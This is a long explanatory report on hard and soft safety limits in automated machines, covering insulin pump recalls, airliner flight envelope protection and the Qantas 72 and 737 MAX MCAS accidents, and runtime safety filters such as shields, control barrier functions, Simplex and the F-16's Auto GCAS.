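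Abbott traced the fault to one production line and said it had corrected the cause. It asked users to check their sensors' serial numbers, throw away any affected sensors, and order free replacements. Changing the maximum dose would not have helped. A minimum dose might have, but it would be dangerous whenever a low reading was correct.

### Pods that leaked

The Omnipod 5, made by the American company Insulet, is a small insulin pump that sticks to the skin. In March 2026 Insulet recalled some batches because a tube inside could tear and let insulin leak into the device instead of reaching the body. Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* says the injuries included hospital stays and cases of ketoacidosis, but no one died. The company sent free replacements and changed its manufacturing and quality checks.

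The program could send the right command and the patient could still receive too little insulin. A limit on commands can't correct this, and a cap on active insulin can make it worse. If the program orders 3 units and 2 of them leak, it still counts all 3 as active. With a cap of 3, it can't order more until that insulin has had time to wear off, even if glucose keeps rising.

A program could compare predicted glucose with measured glucose and raise an alarm if insulin seems to have no effect. But an unannounced meal or an illness also raises glucose, so the alarm would often be false. If a sensor reading too high caused the alarm and the program responded by giving more insulin, it would cause an overdose.

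### Pumps that stopped

A blocked tube can also keep insulin from reaching the body, so pumps check for blockages and stop when they detect one. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages. According to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026), which relays the FDA's announcement, the pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. It recommended removing the identified pumps from use and issued new instructions for all other Mobi pumps. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

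Several earlier faults in Tandem's pumps ended in the same way:

| Pump | Fault that stopped the insulin | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Mobi, 2026 | False detection of a blockage | 1,248 serious |
| Mobi, 2025 | False detection of a failed motor | 4 serious |
| t:slim X2, 2025 | Faulty speaker | 59 |
| t:slim X2, 2024 | Phone app that drained the battery | 224 |

The speaker figure comes from the American College of Physicians' notice *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025), which also mentions 700 reports of very high glucose or a need for medical treatment. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* explains the battery fault. The phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant radio contact drained the pump's battery. The app was meant to make the pump more convenient, and people would not normally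 consider it part of the safety system.

Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which also lists Tandem's earlier recalls, identifies the motor in the second case as the one that makes the pump vibrate for alerts, not the one that pushes the insulin. A software error made the pump report this motor as broken, and the pump stopped delivering insulin. In both this case and the speaker case, insulin delivery stopped because of a problem with a part that warns the user. A working pump with a broken speaker is usually less dangerous than no pump, though the design makes some sense because a pump that can't sound an alarm can't warn its user of other problems.

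Tandem's remedies were mostly software updates. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports an update for the false motor failure, covering more than 17,700 pumps, that users could install through the phone app. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a planned update for the faulty speakers that would detect failures earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. In the meantime, anyone whose pump showed the fault had to switch to a backup method and ask for a new pump.

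Faults can also make a pump deliver extra insulin. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* (2025), a copy of an FDA record, describes a software defect in 122,958 devices that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction bolus. The FDA rated the recall Class II, one step below the most serious. Dose limits handle this kind of fault best, since they cap the size of the bolus.

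### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping insulin is usually the right response to a real low. It can't remove the insulin already in the body, but it keeps the low from getting deeper. Low glucose can become an emergency faster than high glucose, so when a program can't reliably predict which is coming, it makes sense to deliver less insulin for a short time.

A stopped pump becomes more dangerous as the hours pass. Suppose a pump stops at midnight because of a false blockage and its user sleeps through the alarm until 7. At a preset rate of 1 unit an hour, the user misses 7 units. By the same arithmetic, their blood sugar would rise by 350 mg/dL, although the real rise would be smaller because the body gets rid of some sugar in urine. Automated pumps generally use only rapid-acting insulin, so the user has no long-acting dose to fall back on, and ketoacidosis becomes a serious risk.

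One safeguard is to limit how long a pump can suspend insulin. The first Medtronic pumps that stopped insulin when glucose was low resumed the preset flow after two hours if the user didn't respond. This design protects against both a real low and a sensor that reads falsely low for a long time, but it may resume insulin while the user is still low.

Returning to the preset rate works well if the sensor or program has failed but the pump still works. According to an FDA recall record, a version of Control-IQ+ on 85 pumps could misread the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data and give too much or too little insulin. The remedy was to turn off Control-IQ+ and let the pump follow its preset rates, as an ordinary insulin pump does. This fallback doesn't correct for food, exercise or illness, but the user and their doctor already know roughly how it behaves.

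A blockage is harder to deal with because no pump setting helps if the tube is blocked. If the pump keeps pushing, pressure builds up, and the user may get a sudden extra dose when the blockage clears. Stopping the pump avoids this but causes harm if the tube was clear all along. The pump could automatically try again after a few minutes with a small amount of insulin, which would resolve some false alarms without waiting for the user. If the second attempt also fails, the user needs to change the tubing or inject insulin by hand. According to the FDA record for Control-IQ+, users should carry backup supplies at all times, but a sleeping user can use them only if the alarm wakes them.

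## Airliner flight controls that limit or override the pilot

Modern airliners carry software that keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft, rolling it too far or overloading its wings. Engineers wrote the software's rules rather than training it on data, so it isn't AI. Its failures are useful evidence about hard limits because accident investigators reconstructed them to within fractions of a second and published the results. The most detailed accounts are *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), and the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) on a 2018 Lion Air crash.

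### What the computers limit

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, most of the pilot's controls have no mechanical link to the surfaces that steer it. The pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers read its position and send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators. The computers can therefore change a command before it reaches the tail or the wings. Flight envelope protection is the part of the software that does this to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

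The angle of attack, one of the protected quantities, is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the flow over the wing breaks up and lift falls rapidly, which is called a stall. The load factor, another protected quantity, is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns.

The ATSB lists five protections on the Airbus A330. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners typically have these limits:

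| Quantity | Danger beyond the limit | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | The wing stalls | Just below the stall angle |
| Load factor | The structure breaks | 2.5 upwards, 1 downwards (flaps retracted) |
| Bank | The aircraft loses height in a tightening turn | 67° |
| Pitch | The aircraft loses speed or dives | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down |
| Speed | Air forces damage the aircraft | Slightly above the maximum operating speed |

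The limits on bank angle and load factor are related. In a level turn with bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ, or about 2.6 at 67°. A pilot who banks any further can't hold altitude without exceeding the load limit.

Near a limit, the computers change how the aircraft responds to the sidestick. Up to 33° of bank, moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate, and the aircraft keeps its bank when the pilot lets go. Beyond 33°, the pilot has to hold the stick over to maintain the bank, and holding it fully over gives 67°. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 33°.

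The angle of attack works in a similar way. Once it passes a threshold α₁, the stick commands an angle of attack directly:

α = α₁ + k(α₂ − α₁),

where α₂ is the highest permitted angle and k runs from 0 with the stick centred to 1 with it fully back. If α₁ were 8° and α₂ 11°, a stick pulled halfway back would command 9.5°. No position of the stick commands a stall.

These are outcome constraints because they limit the aircraft's motion rather than the movement of the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. To enforce them, the computers sometimes have to act without the pilot. If the measured angle of attack exceeds the maximum, the computers lower the nose whatever the pilot does with the stick. A false measurement can therefore cause them to issue dangerous commands.

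### When the sensors disagree

Airbus's software has three sets of rules, called control laws. Normal law provides all the protections. After certain faults, the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some protections, including the one against stalling, and changes others. After further faults, they switch to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's controls directly, with no protections.

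Flight computers turn off some protections when sensor data is unreliable, on the reasoning that no protection is better than one based on bad data. But pilots then lose the protection in a confusing situation, when they may need it most. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched from normal law, which would have prevented a stall, to alternate law, which did not. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

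### Airbus's limits and Boeing's

Boeing has traditionally let pilots override flight-control limits. On the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, the control wheel resists when the bank exceeds about 35°, and the control column gets heavier as the aircraft nears a stall. A pilot can overcome both by applying enough force. This resembles a soft limit on an infusion pump, except that the pump's user overrides the limit by confirming the setting.

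The case for Airbus's approach is that pilots make mistakes under pressure and have little time to correct them. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will pull the aircraft up as hard as they can without stalling or overloading it. Without this protection, the pilot has to find that limit by feel and may pull too gently or too hard.

The case for Boeing's approach is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and a damaged aircraft is better than a crashed one. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out with a load factor of about 5, twice the design limit, and landed with a badly damaged tail. The radius of a pull-out at speed v is roughly

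r = v² ÷ (g(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor. Pulling out at 2.5 instead of 5 takes about 2.7 times as much height. But an Airbus-style bank limit might have stopped the roll that began the dive, so the same accident supports both sides.

Accident counts don't show which approach is safer either, because both companies' airliners crash very rarely and differ in many other ways. Boeing's approach has an obvious advantage when the software is wrong, provided the pilot is strong enough to overcome it.

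### Two false readings, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. These units supply the flight control computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack. Two minutes later the computers needlessly lowered the nose to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft dropped 650 feet.

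The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened.

To calculate the angle of attack, the Airbus computers averaged the readings from sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and used all three sensors' readings to check for errors. Airbus did not use the middle of the three readings, which would have prevented a single false value from having any effect, because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong too.

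If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers stored the last good result and used it for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. After 1.2 seconds they took one fresh average without comparing it with the third sensor and without their usual rate limit. The ATSB's reconstruction shows how two false readings got through:

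| Seconds after the first false reading | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The computers detected the error and kept using the last good value, 2.3° |
| Less than 1 | The first false reading ended, so the computers didn't reject the unit |
| 1.2 | A second false reading of 50.6° was present, and the computers averaged it with 2.3° to get about 26° |
| About 1.6 | The second false reading ended, but the rate limit let the stored value fall only gradually |
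| About 3 | The value fell below the threshold and the nose-down command ended |

A reading of 26° would normally mean a deep stall, so stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. The maximum nose-down movement was 15°. The captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

The rate limit normally softens the effect of a bad reading, but here it also made the effect last longer. The false reading lasted about 0.4 seconds after the computers accepted it, but the command it caused lasted more than four times as long.

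The software also checked whether the averaged value was between −10° and +30°. If it wasn't, the computers would switch to alternate law and drop stall protection. The false average of 26° was just inside that range. If the second false reading had been above 57.7°, the average would have exceeded 30° and the computers should have dropped the 4° contribution from stall protection, which might have reduced the number of injuries.

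### Why the spare computers didn't help

The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. Each computer runs its calculations in two separate channels as a check, using software that different teams wrote from the same specification. This protects against a mistake by one team, but the flaw was in the specification's rules for handling the readings, so both channels had it.

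The self-check detected a difference because the channels sampled the false readings at slightly different moments. Another computer then took over control of the elevators from the first. It followed the same rules and received the same bad data, and it commanded a second pitch-down less than three minutes after the first. By then, accumulated faults had caused the system to drop to alternate law, which removed stall protection and made the second drop less severe.

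The pilots had two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down, but little chance to find the problem. Most of the warnings they received were spurious, the faulty unit's air data fault light stayed off, and the A330 doesn't display the angle of attack to its crew. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

Afterwards, Airbus introduced a procedure for shutting down a unit that behaved this way. In December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 used it to shut off the false air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is only weak evidence that the procedure works, because the unit from flight 72 had behaved similarly in 2006, and the aircraft did not pitch down then either, even though the crew left the unit's air data on for 30 minutes.

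The designers had kept brief errors from triggering stall protection below 500 feet by making it act only after the angle-of-attack reading had stayed too high for two seconds. By then, the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The other nose-down function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Simulations just above 500 feet showed the aircraft losing less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered a fatal crash from this flaw very unlikely.

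It was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours, and certification rules allowed a failure with these consequences up to once in 10 million hours. But with only one event, the estimated rate is very uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could have been nearly five times the observed rate, which would exceed the allowance. Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from any single unit can't affect it, according to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*.

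Two units that are wrong together are harder to handle because they can outvote the correct one. Airbus had considered this case and judged it extremely improbable, which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321, a smaller Airbus with different software, froze at similar angles during a climb. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The crew restored normal handling by switching off air data units, which disabled the protection.

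### How MCAS steps added up

Boeing's 737 MAX has conventional controls, but it also has a new automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Regulations require the control column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack rises. According to *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration, MCAS produces this extra force when the angle of attack is high and the flaps are retracted. An airliner should never reach such an angle in normal flight.

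MCAS turns the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots use the same surface for trim, a lasting adjustment that saves them from constantly holding the column. In principle MCAS fitted Boeing's tradition, because a heavier column still leaves the pilot in charge. But a stabilizer that turns far enough can overpower the elevators, which the column controls.

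The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. At low speed, it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° per activation, at about 0.27° a second, so a full activation took just over nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it and trim the nose back up with a switch on the column. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start another full activation if the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack.

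If MCAS moves the stabilizer by m degrees each time and the pilot takes back p degrees, the total movement after n rounds is

n(m − p).

This has no limit, except the end of the stabilizer's travel, unless the pilot takes back at least m every time. In the next table, the starting value of 6.6 is the trim setting that KNKT's report gives for Lion Air flight 610 before take-off. One unit of trim is one degree of stabilizer, and zero is close to fully nose-down. The rest is an invented case in which MCAS uses its full 2.5° and the pilot takes back 1.5°:

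| Round | Setting after MCAS acts | Setting after the pilot responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Every step is within the limit, as every command was in the overflowing tank, but the fifth moves the stabilizer almost to the end of its travel. The limit applied to each movement regardless of where the stabilizer started. Each partial correction by the pilot also allowed another step.

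Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Near the end he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the stabilizer moved almost fully nose-down. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

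### The pilots as a backstop

The crew could disable MCAS with two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The design relied on pilots to recognise the problem and do this quickly. Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash partly on false assumptions about how pilots would respond (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

KNKT's timeline shows that the crew had much else to deal with. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. Within the next 37 seconds, the crew had a brief take-off configuration warning, a disagreement between the two airspeed displays, an instruction to change radio frequency, and a disagreement between the two altitude displays. MCAS had not yet acted, because it works only when the flaps are up.

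The crew began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but didn't identify the runaway stabilizer. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. A warning that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed would have pointed to the sensor, but it wasn't available on this aircraft.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely in Jakarta. But when they reported the aircraft's faults, they left out the shaking column and their use of the switches, so the next crew did not have the most useful clues. The fault also looked less serious because the first crew had coped with it.

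The Ethiopian crew knew of the Lion Air crash and used the switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. By then the aircraft was flying very fast with the nose trimmed down, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots couldn't move the stabilizer with the hand wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Three crews faced this fault, and one landed. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they do not support assuming that pilots will fail only one time in ten, the conventional allowance for an alarm and its operator. The Ethiopian accident also shows that a correct response can come too late to work.

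### The redesigned MCAS

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash. In November 2020 the FAA ordered new flight control software with three main changes to MCAS:

| Change | Effect with Lion Air's faulty sensor | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time | The 21° difference would have switched it off | The two sensors don't share the same error |
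| MCAS acts only once per high-angle event | Constant false readings would have caused one step, not many | The software correctly detects when an event has ended |
| MCAS can't move the stabilizer beyond the point where the column alone still controls pitch | The crew could have held the nose up without using trim | Engineers calculated the column's power correctly |

Comparing the two sensors' readings would by itself probably have prevented the Lion Air crash. The aircraft's recorder shows a 21° difference between them during the take-off run, before MCAS could act. However, with only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. It also can't detect the error if both sensors read too high by a similar amount.

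The new limit on the stabilizer's position also protects in that case, and when a reading repeatedly crosses the threshold, which the software might count as separate events. The old limit applied only to the size of each movement, so repeated movements could add up. Boeing described the new limit as a maximum that the pilot can override with the control column, as its design tradition had always required.

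Several commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted MCAS removed. Others, including the families of people who died on the Ethiopian flight, questioned a design that leaves MCAS unavailable after a failure. The FAA answered that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, since the pilot can lower the angle of attack by pushing the column forward. A function may switch off after a single failure only if the aircraft can do without it. MCAS meets that condition, so being off is an easy safe state for it, and an insulin pump has no equivalent.

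The FAA also required the missing alert for when sensors disagree, new crew procedures, greater separation between certain wires, and checks that block faulty stabilizer commands from the flight control computers. With regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, it concluded that pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator. The redesign therefore still relies on the pilot to counteract the function if it goes wrong, but it gives the pilot better information and makes the function less powerful.

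### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, according to the American accident investigators' preliminary report, republished in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). But four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

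*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The BEA thought the pitch-down probably happened during a switch from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The autopilot stayed on throughout, so the correction didn't depend on the pilots' reactions.

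Airbus traced the likely cause to one ELAC model running software version L104. Intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, according to an Airbus statement quoted by AirInsight. EASA, the European regulator, says a software update had introduced the weakness. The ATSB had considered a similar explanation for the fault on Qantas flight 72, a high-energy particle striking a chip, but didn't have enough evidence to confirm it. The A320 explanation was also provisional at the time of the American preliminary report, which called the software design only a possible contributing factor and said the investigation was continuing.

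Although the drop was small, around 6,000 aircraft needed new software or hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. On 28 November 2025, EASA issued an emergency order that took effect the next day. It required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

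EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updated the order in July, explains that the order was urgent because the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevators far enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. Load factor protection is supposed to prevent this, but on the A320 the ELACs both calculate the protections and move the elevators. A fault in one of these computers can therefore produce a dangerous command and defeat the limit that should block it. Other computers monitor the ELACs and can take over, but only after they detect the fault.

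The immediate remedy was to go back to the previous software version, L103+, which was reasonable because the L104 update had introduced the weakness. The 2026 directive keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install other computers that Airbus has approved.

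## Filters that check each command against the state of the machine

A fixed limit has to allow every command the machine will ever need, so it also allows those commands when they are dangerous. A safety filter checks each command against the machine's current state. It passes the command on if the machine will still be able to avoid danger afterwards, and otherwise corrects or replaces it. The flight envelope protections on airliners are filters that engineers designed by hand, each for one type of aircraft. Engineers can also build filters using general methods, some of which come with a proof that the machine will never enter a forbidden state as long as certain assumptions hold.

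Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) why filters suit learned controllers. Like a fixed limit, a filter works whatever the controller computes, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the filter again, and a large neural network is no harder to filter than a short formula. They add that a filter should not be the only reason to trust the controller.

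### Safe sets

A robot that isn't touching a wall is in an allowed state, but it may already be certain to hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. A filter that only checked for collisions would intervene too late.

The filter therefore needs a safe set, which is a set S of allowed states that the machine is able to stay in. For each state s in S, there must be a permitted command a such that

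f(s, a, w) is in S for every disturbance w in W,

where f is the model of the machine and W is the set of disturbances the designer has assumed. Since the next state is also in S, it has a suitable command too, and so on indefinitely. The definition says only that the machine *can* stay in S. The filter makes sure that it does.

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 2 m from a wall. It can brake at 2 m/s². At speed v and braking b, it stops in

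v² ÷ 2b = 4 ÷ 4 = 1 m.

If the filter can change the command only every 0.2 seconds, the robot may travel another 0.4 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. That leaves 0.6 m to spare, so the robot is in the safe set. At 3 m/s it would need 2.85 m, and no command could prevent a crash.

Few machines have such a simple formula. One general method divides the range of each quantity into steps and works backwards from the forbidden states to find every grid point from which the machine can't avoid reaching one. With 100 steps per quantity, the robot's distance and speed give 10,000 points, but the position and velocity of a drone in three dimensions give a trillion. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that this method finds nearly the largest possible set of safe states, but the computation it needs grows exponentially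 with the number of quantities. Much of the research on filters is about avoiding this growth in computation.

### Shields

A shield blocks every action that could make a forbidden state unavoidable. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the calculation as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. In outline, it works like this:

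1. Divide the machine's possible states into a finite number and mark the forbidden ones.
2. In every other state, cross out each action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The shield permits the actions that remain. In a small example, the robot's distance from the wall is in whole metres and its speed is in whole metres per second. Each second it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves at the new speed. If it is 1 m from the wall at speed 2, even slowing to 1 takes it into the wall, so the calculation marks that state in the first round. If it is 3 m away at speed 3, slowing to 2 leaves it 1 m away at speed 2, which is already marked, so the calculation marks the earlier state in the second round. At 4 m and speed 3, the robot can still stop in time by slowing to 2, then 1, then 0,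 so the shield lets it slow down and blocks every other action.

This kind of shield blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. But stopping may itself be harmful, since a vehicle that brakes too hard can injure its passengers even if it hits nothing. Cano and colleagues extend shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. These limits depend on several successive positions, so the shield has to store some of them, which increases the number of states to check. Handling speed first saves work, because the acceleration calculation can then skip every state that breaks the speed limit.

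A shield also needs a model of which actions are dangerous in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this requirement the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state.

### Control barrier functions

A shield picks from a list of actions, but many machines accept any value in a range. A control barrier function suits these machines. It is a formula h(s) that equals zero at the edge of the safe set and is positive inside it. If the robot can change its braking continuously, without the 0.2-second delay, a suitable formula is

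h = d − v² ÷ 2b,

where d is the distance to the wall. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 2 m and 2 m/s, h is 1 m.

The filter requires that h never falls too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Well inside the safe set, h may fall fast. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses the edge. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines this condition with the usual minimisation. If the controller proposes the command p, the filter sends the command a that

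minimises (a − p)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh.

A safe proposal goes through unchanged, and the filter replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. For the robot, a is its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(κh ÷ v − 1).

With κ = 1 per second, the robot has to brake by at least 1 m/s² when it is 2 m from the wall. If the controller proposes speeding up by 0.5 m/s², the filter replaces that command with −1 m/s². If it proposes −1.5 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. With κ = 2, the robot may hold its speed at this point, and with κ = 4 it may even speed up. All three settings are safe according to the model, but a high κ delays braking until the robot is near the edge, where a small error matters more.

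With one command, the filter sets an upper limit that changes with the state of the machine. With several, such as steering and braking, it finds the safe combination closest to the one requested, which a computer can often do very quickly. Hobbs and colleagues give the Robotarium as a working example, a laboratory of small robots that people control remotely with their own programs.

Finding h is the difficult part. Using distance alone as h would not work for the robot, because the condition would then limit its speed directly, and no brake can change speed instantly. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that good formulas are hard to find for complex machines. The formulas engineers do find usually cover only part of the largest safe set, so the filter rejects some harmless commands.

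### Predictive filters

A predictive filter approves a command only if it can find a backup plan that starts with that command and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. It doesn't need a map of the whole safe set. For a robot, the safe state can be standing still. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling at a safe height for aeroplanes, which can't stop in the air, and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

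If the controller proposes the command p, the filter looks for a sequence of commands a₀, a₁, … that

minimises (a₀ − p)²,

subject to three conditions: the predicted states follow the model, none of them breaks a limit, and the last one is in the small safe set. The filter then sends only a₀. At the next step it takes a new measurement and plans again.

Suppose the robot's controller keeps proposing 2 m/s and the filter plans every 0.2 seconds:

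- At 2 m from the wall, the robot could continue for one step and then brake fully, which takes 1.4 m. The filter approves.
- At 1.6 m, the same plan leaves 0.2 m to spare. The filter approves again.
- At 1.2 m, the plan no longer fits. The nearest command that has a backup plan is to brake at about 1 m/s² for one step and then brake fully. The filter sends this braking command.

Sometimes the filter finds no new plan, for example because a measurement differs slightly from the prediction. The design in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) then follows the rest of the previous plan, which already leads to safety.

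The filter has to search for a backup plan while the machine is running. For machines with complicated motion, the search can be too slow or fail to find a plan that exists. A version that needs less computation tests one fixed backup, such as full braking, instead of searching for the best one. It intervenes earlier than necessary if a different manoeuvre, such as swerving, would also have worked.

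### Switching to a fallback controller

Engineers can also replace the whole controller instead of changing individual commands. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, trusted fallback controller stands by. A decision module switches to the fallback if the main controller's next command could take the machine to a state from which the fallback can't keep it safe.

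The module also has to decide when to switch back. If braking brings the robot just inside the safe set and the main controller immediately regains control, the robot may speed up again and trigger another switch. Repeated switching wears out equipment and jolts anyone on board. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the module switch back only when the machine is safe and stable. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional design never switches back. The paper's own version does, and it also retrains the neural network that made the mistake. One of the paper's test cases was an artificial pancreas.

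The guarantee depends on the fallback being good enough, which engineers usually try to prove in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighter aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

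The software and hardware that make the switch also have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. Nothing takes over if the decision module crashes, or if the computer that runs all three parts crashes. Spare computers don't help if they share a design fault, as those on the Qantas A330 did, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such faults are common in learned components.

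### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best-documented filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), usually checks a human pilot. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in such crashes, with 24 deaths, according to a test-squadron member quoted by DefenceTalk. The pilots are often distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

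The system uses GPS and a stored map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path is about to come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre. It is therefore a fallback switch with one fixed backup plan. The designers chose a single manoeuvre so that they could verify it in advance and pilots would recognise it. Pulling out of a vertical dive at 400 knots and 5 g takes roughly 1,100 metres of height, so the system has to start the manoeuvre well above the ground.

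Hobbs and colleagues list the design rules in order of priority:

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system stays off during refuelling in the air, at very low speed or if a part it depends on has failed. |
| Do not interfere | It stays off during landing. The pilot can switch it off or reduce the safety buffer for low flying. |
| Prevent collisions | It pulls up when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

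Preventing collisions comes last because a collision avoidance system that pulled up during refuelling could itself cause a collision, and because pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough.

The designers therefore needed to know how late an automatic recovery could begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

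Auto GCAS isn't a hard limit, because the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre. But unlike a soft limit on an infusion pump, it acts unless somebody stops it, so it also protects a pilot who can't respond.

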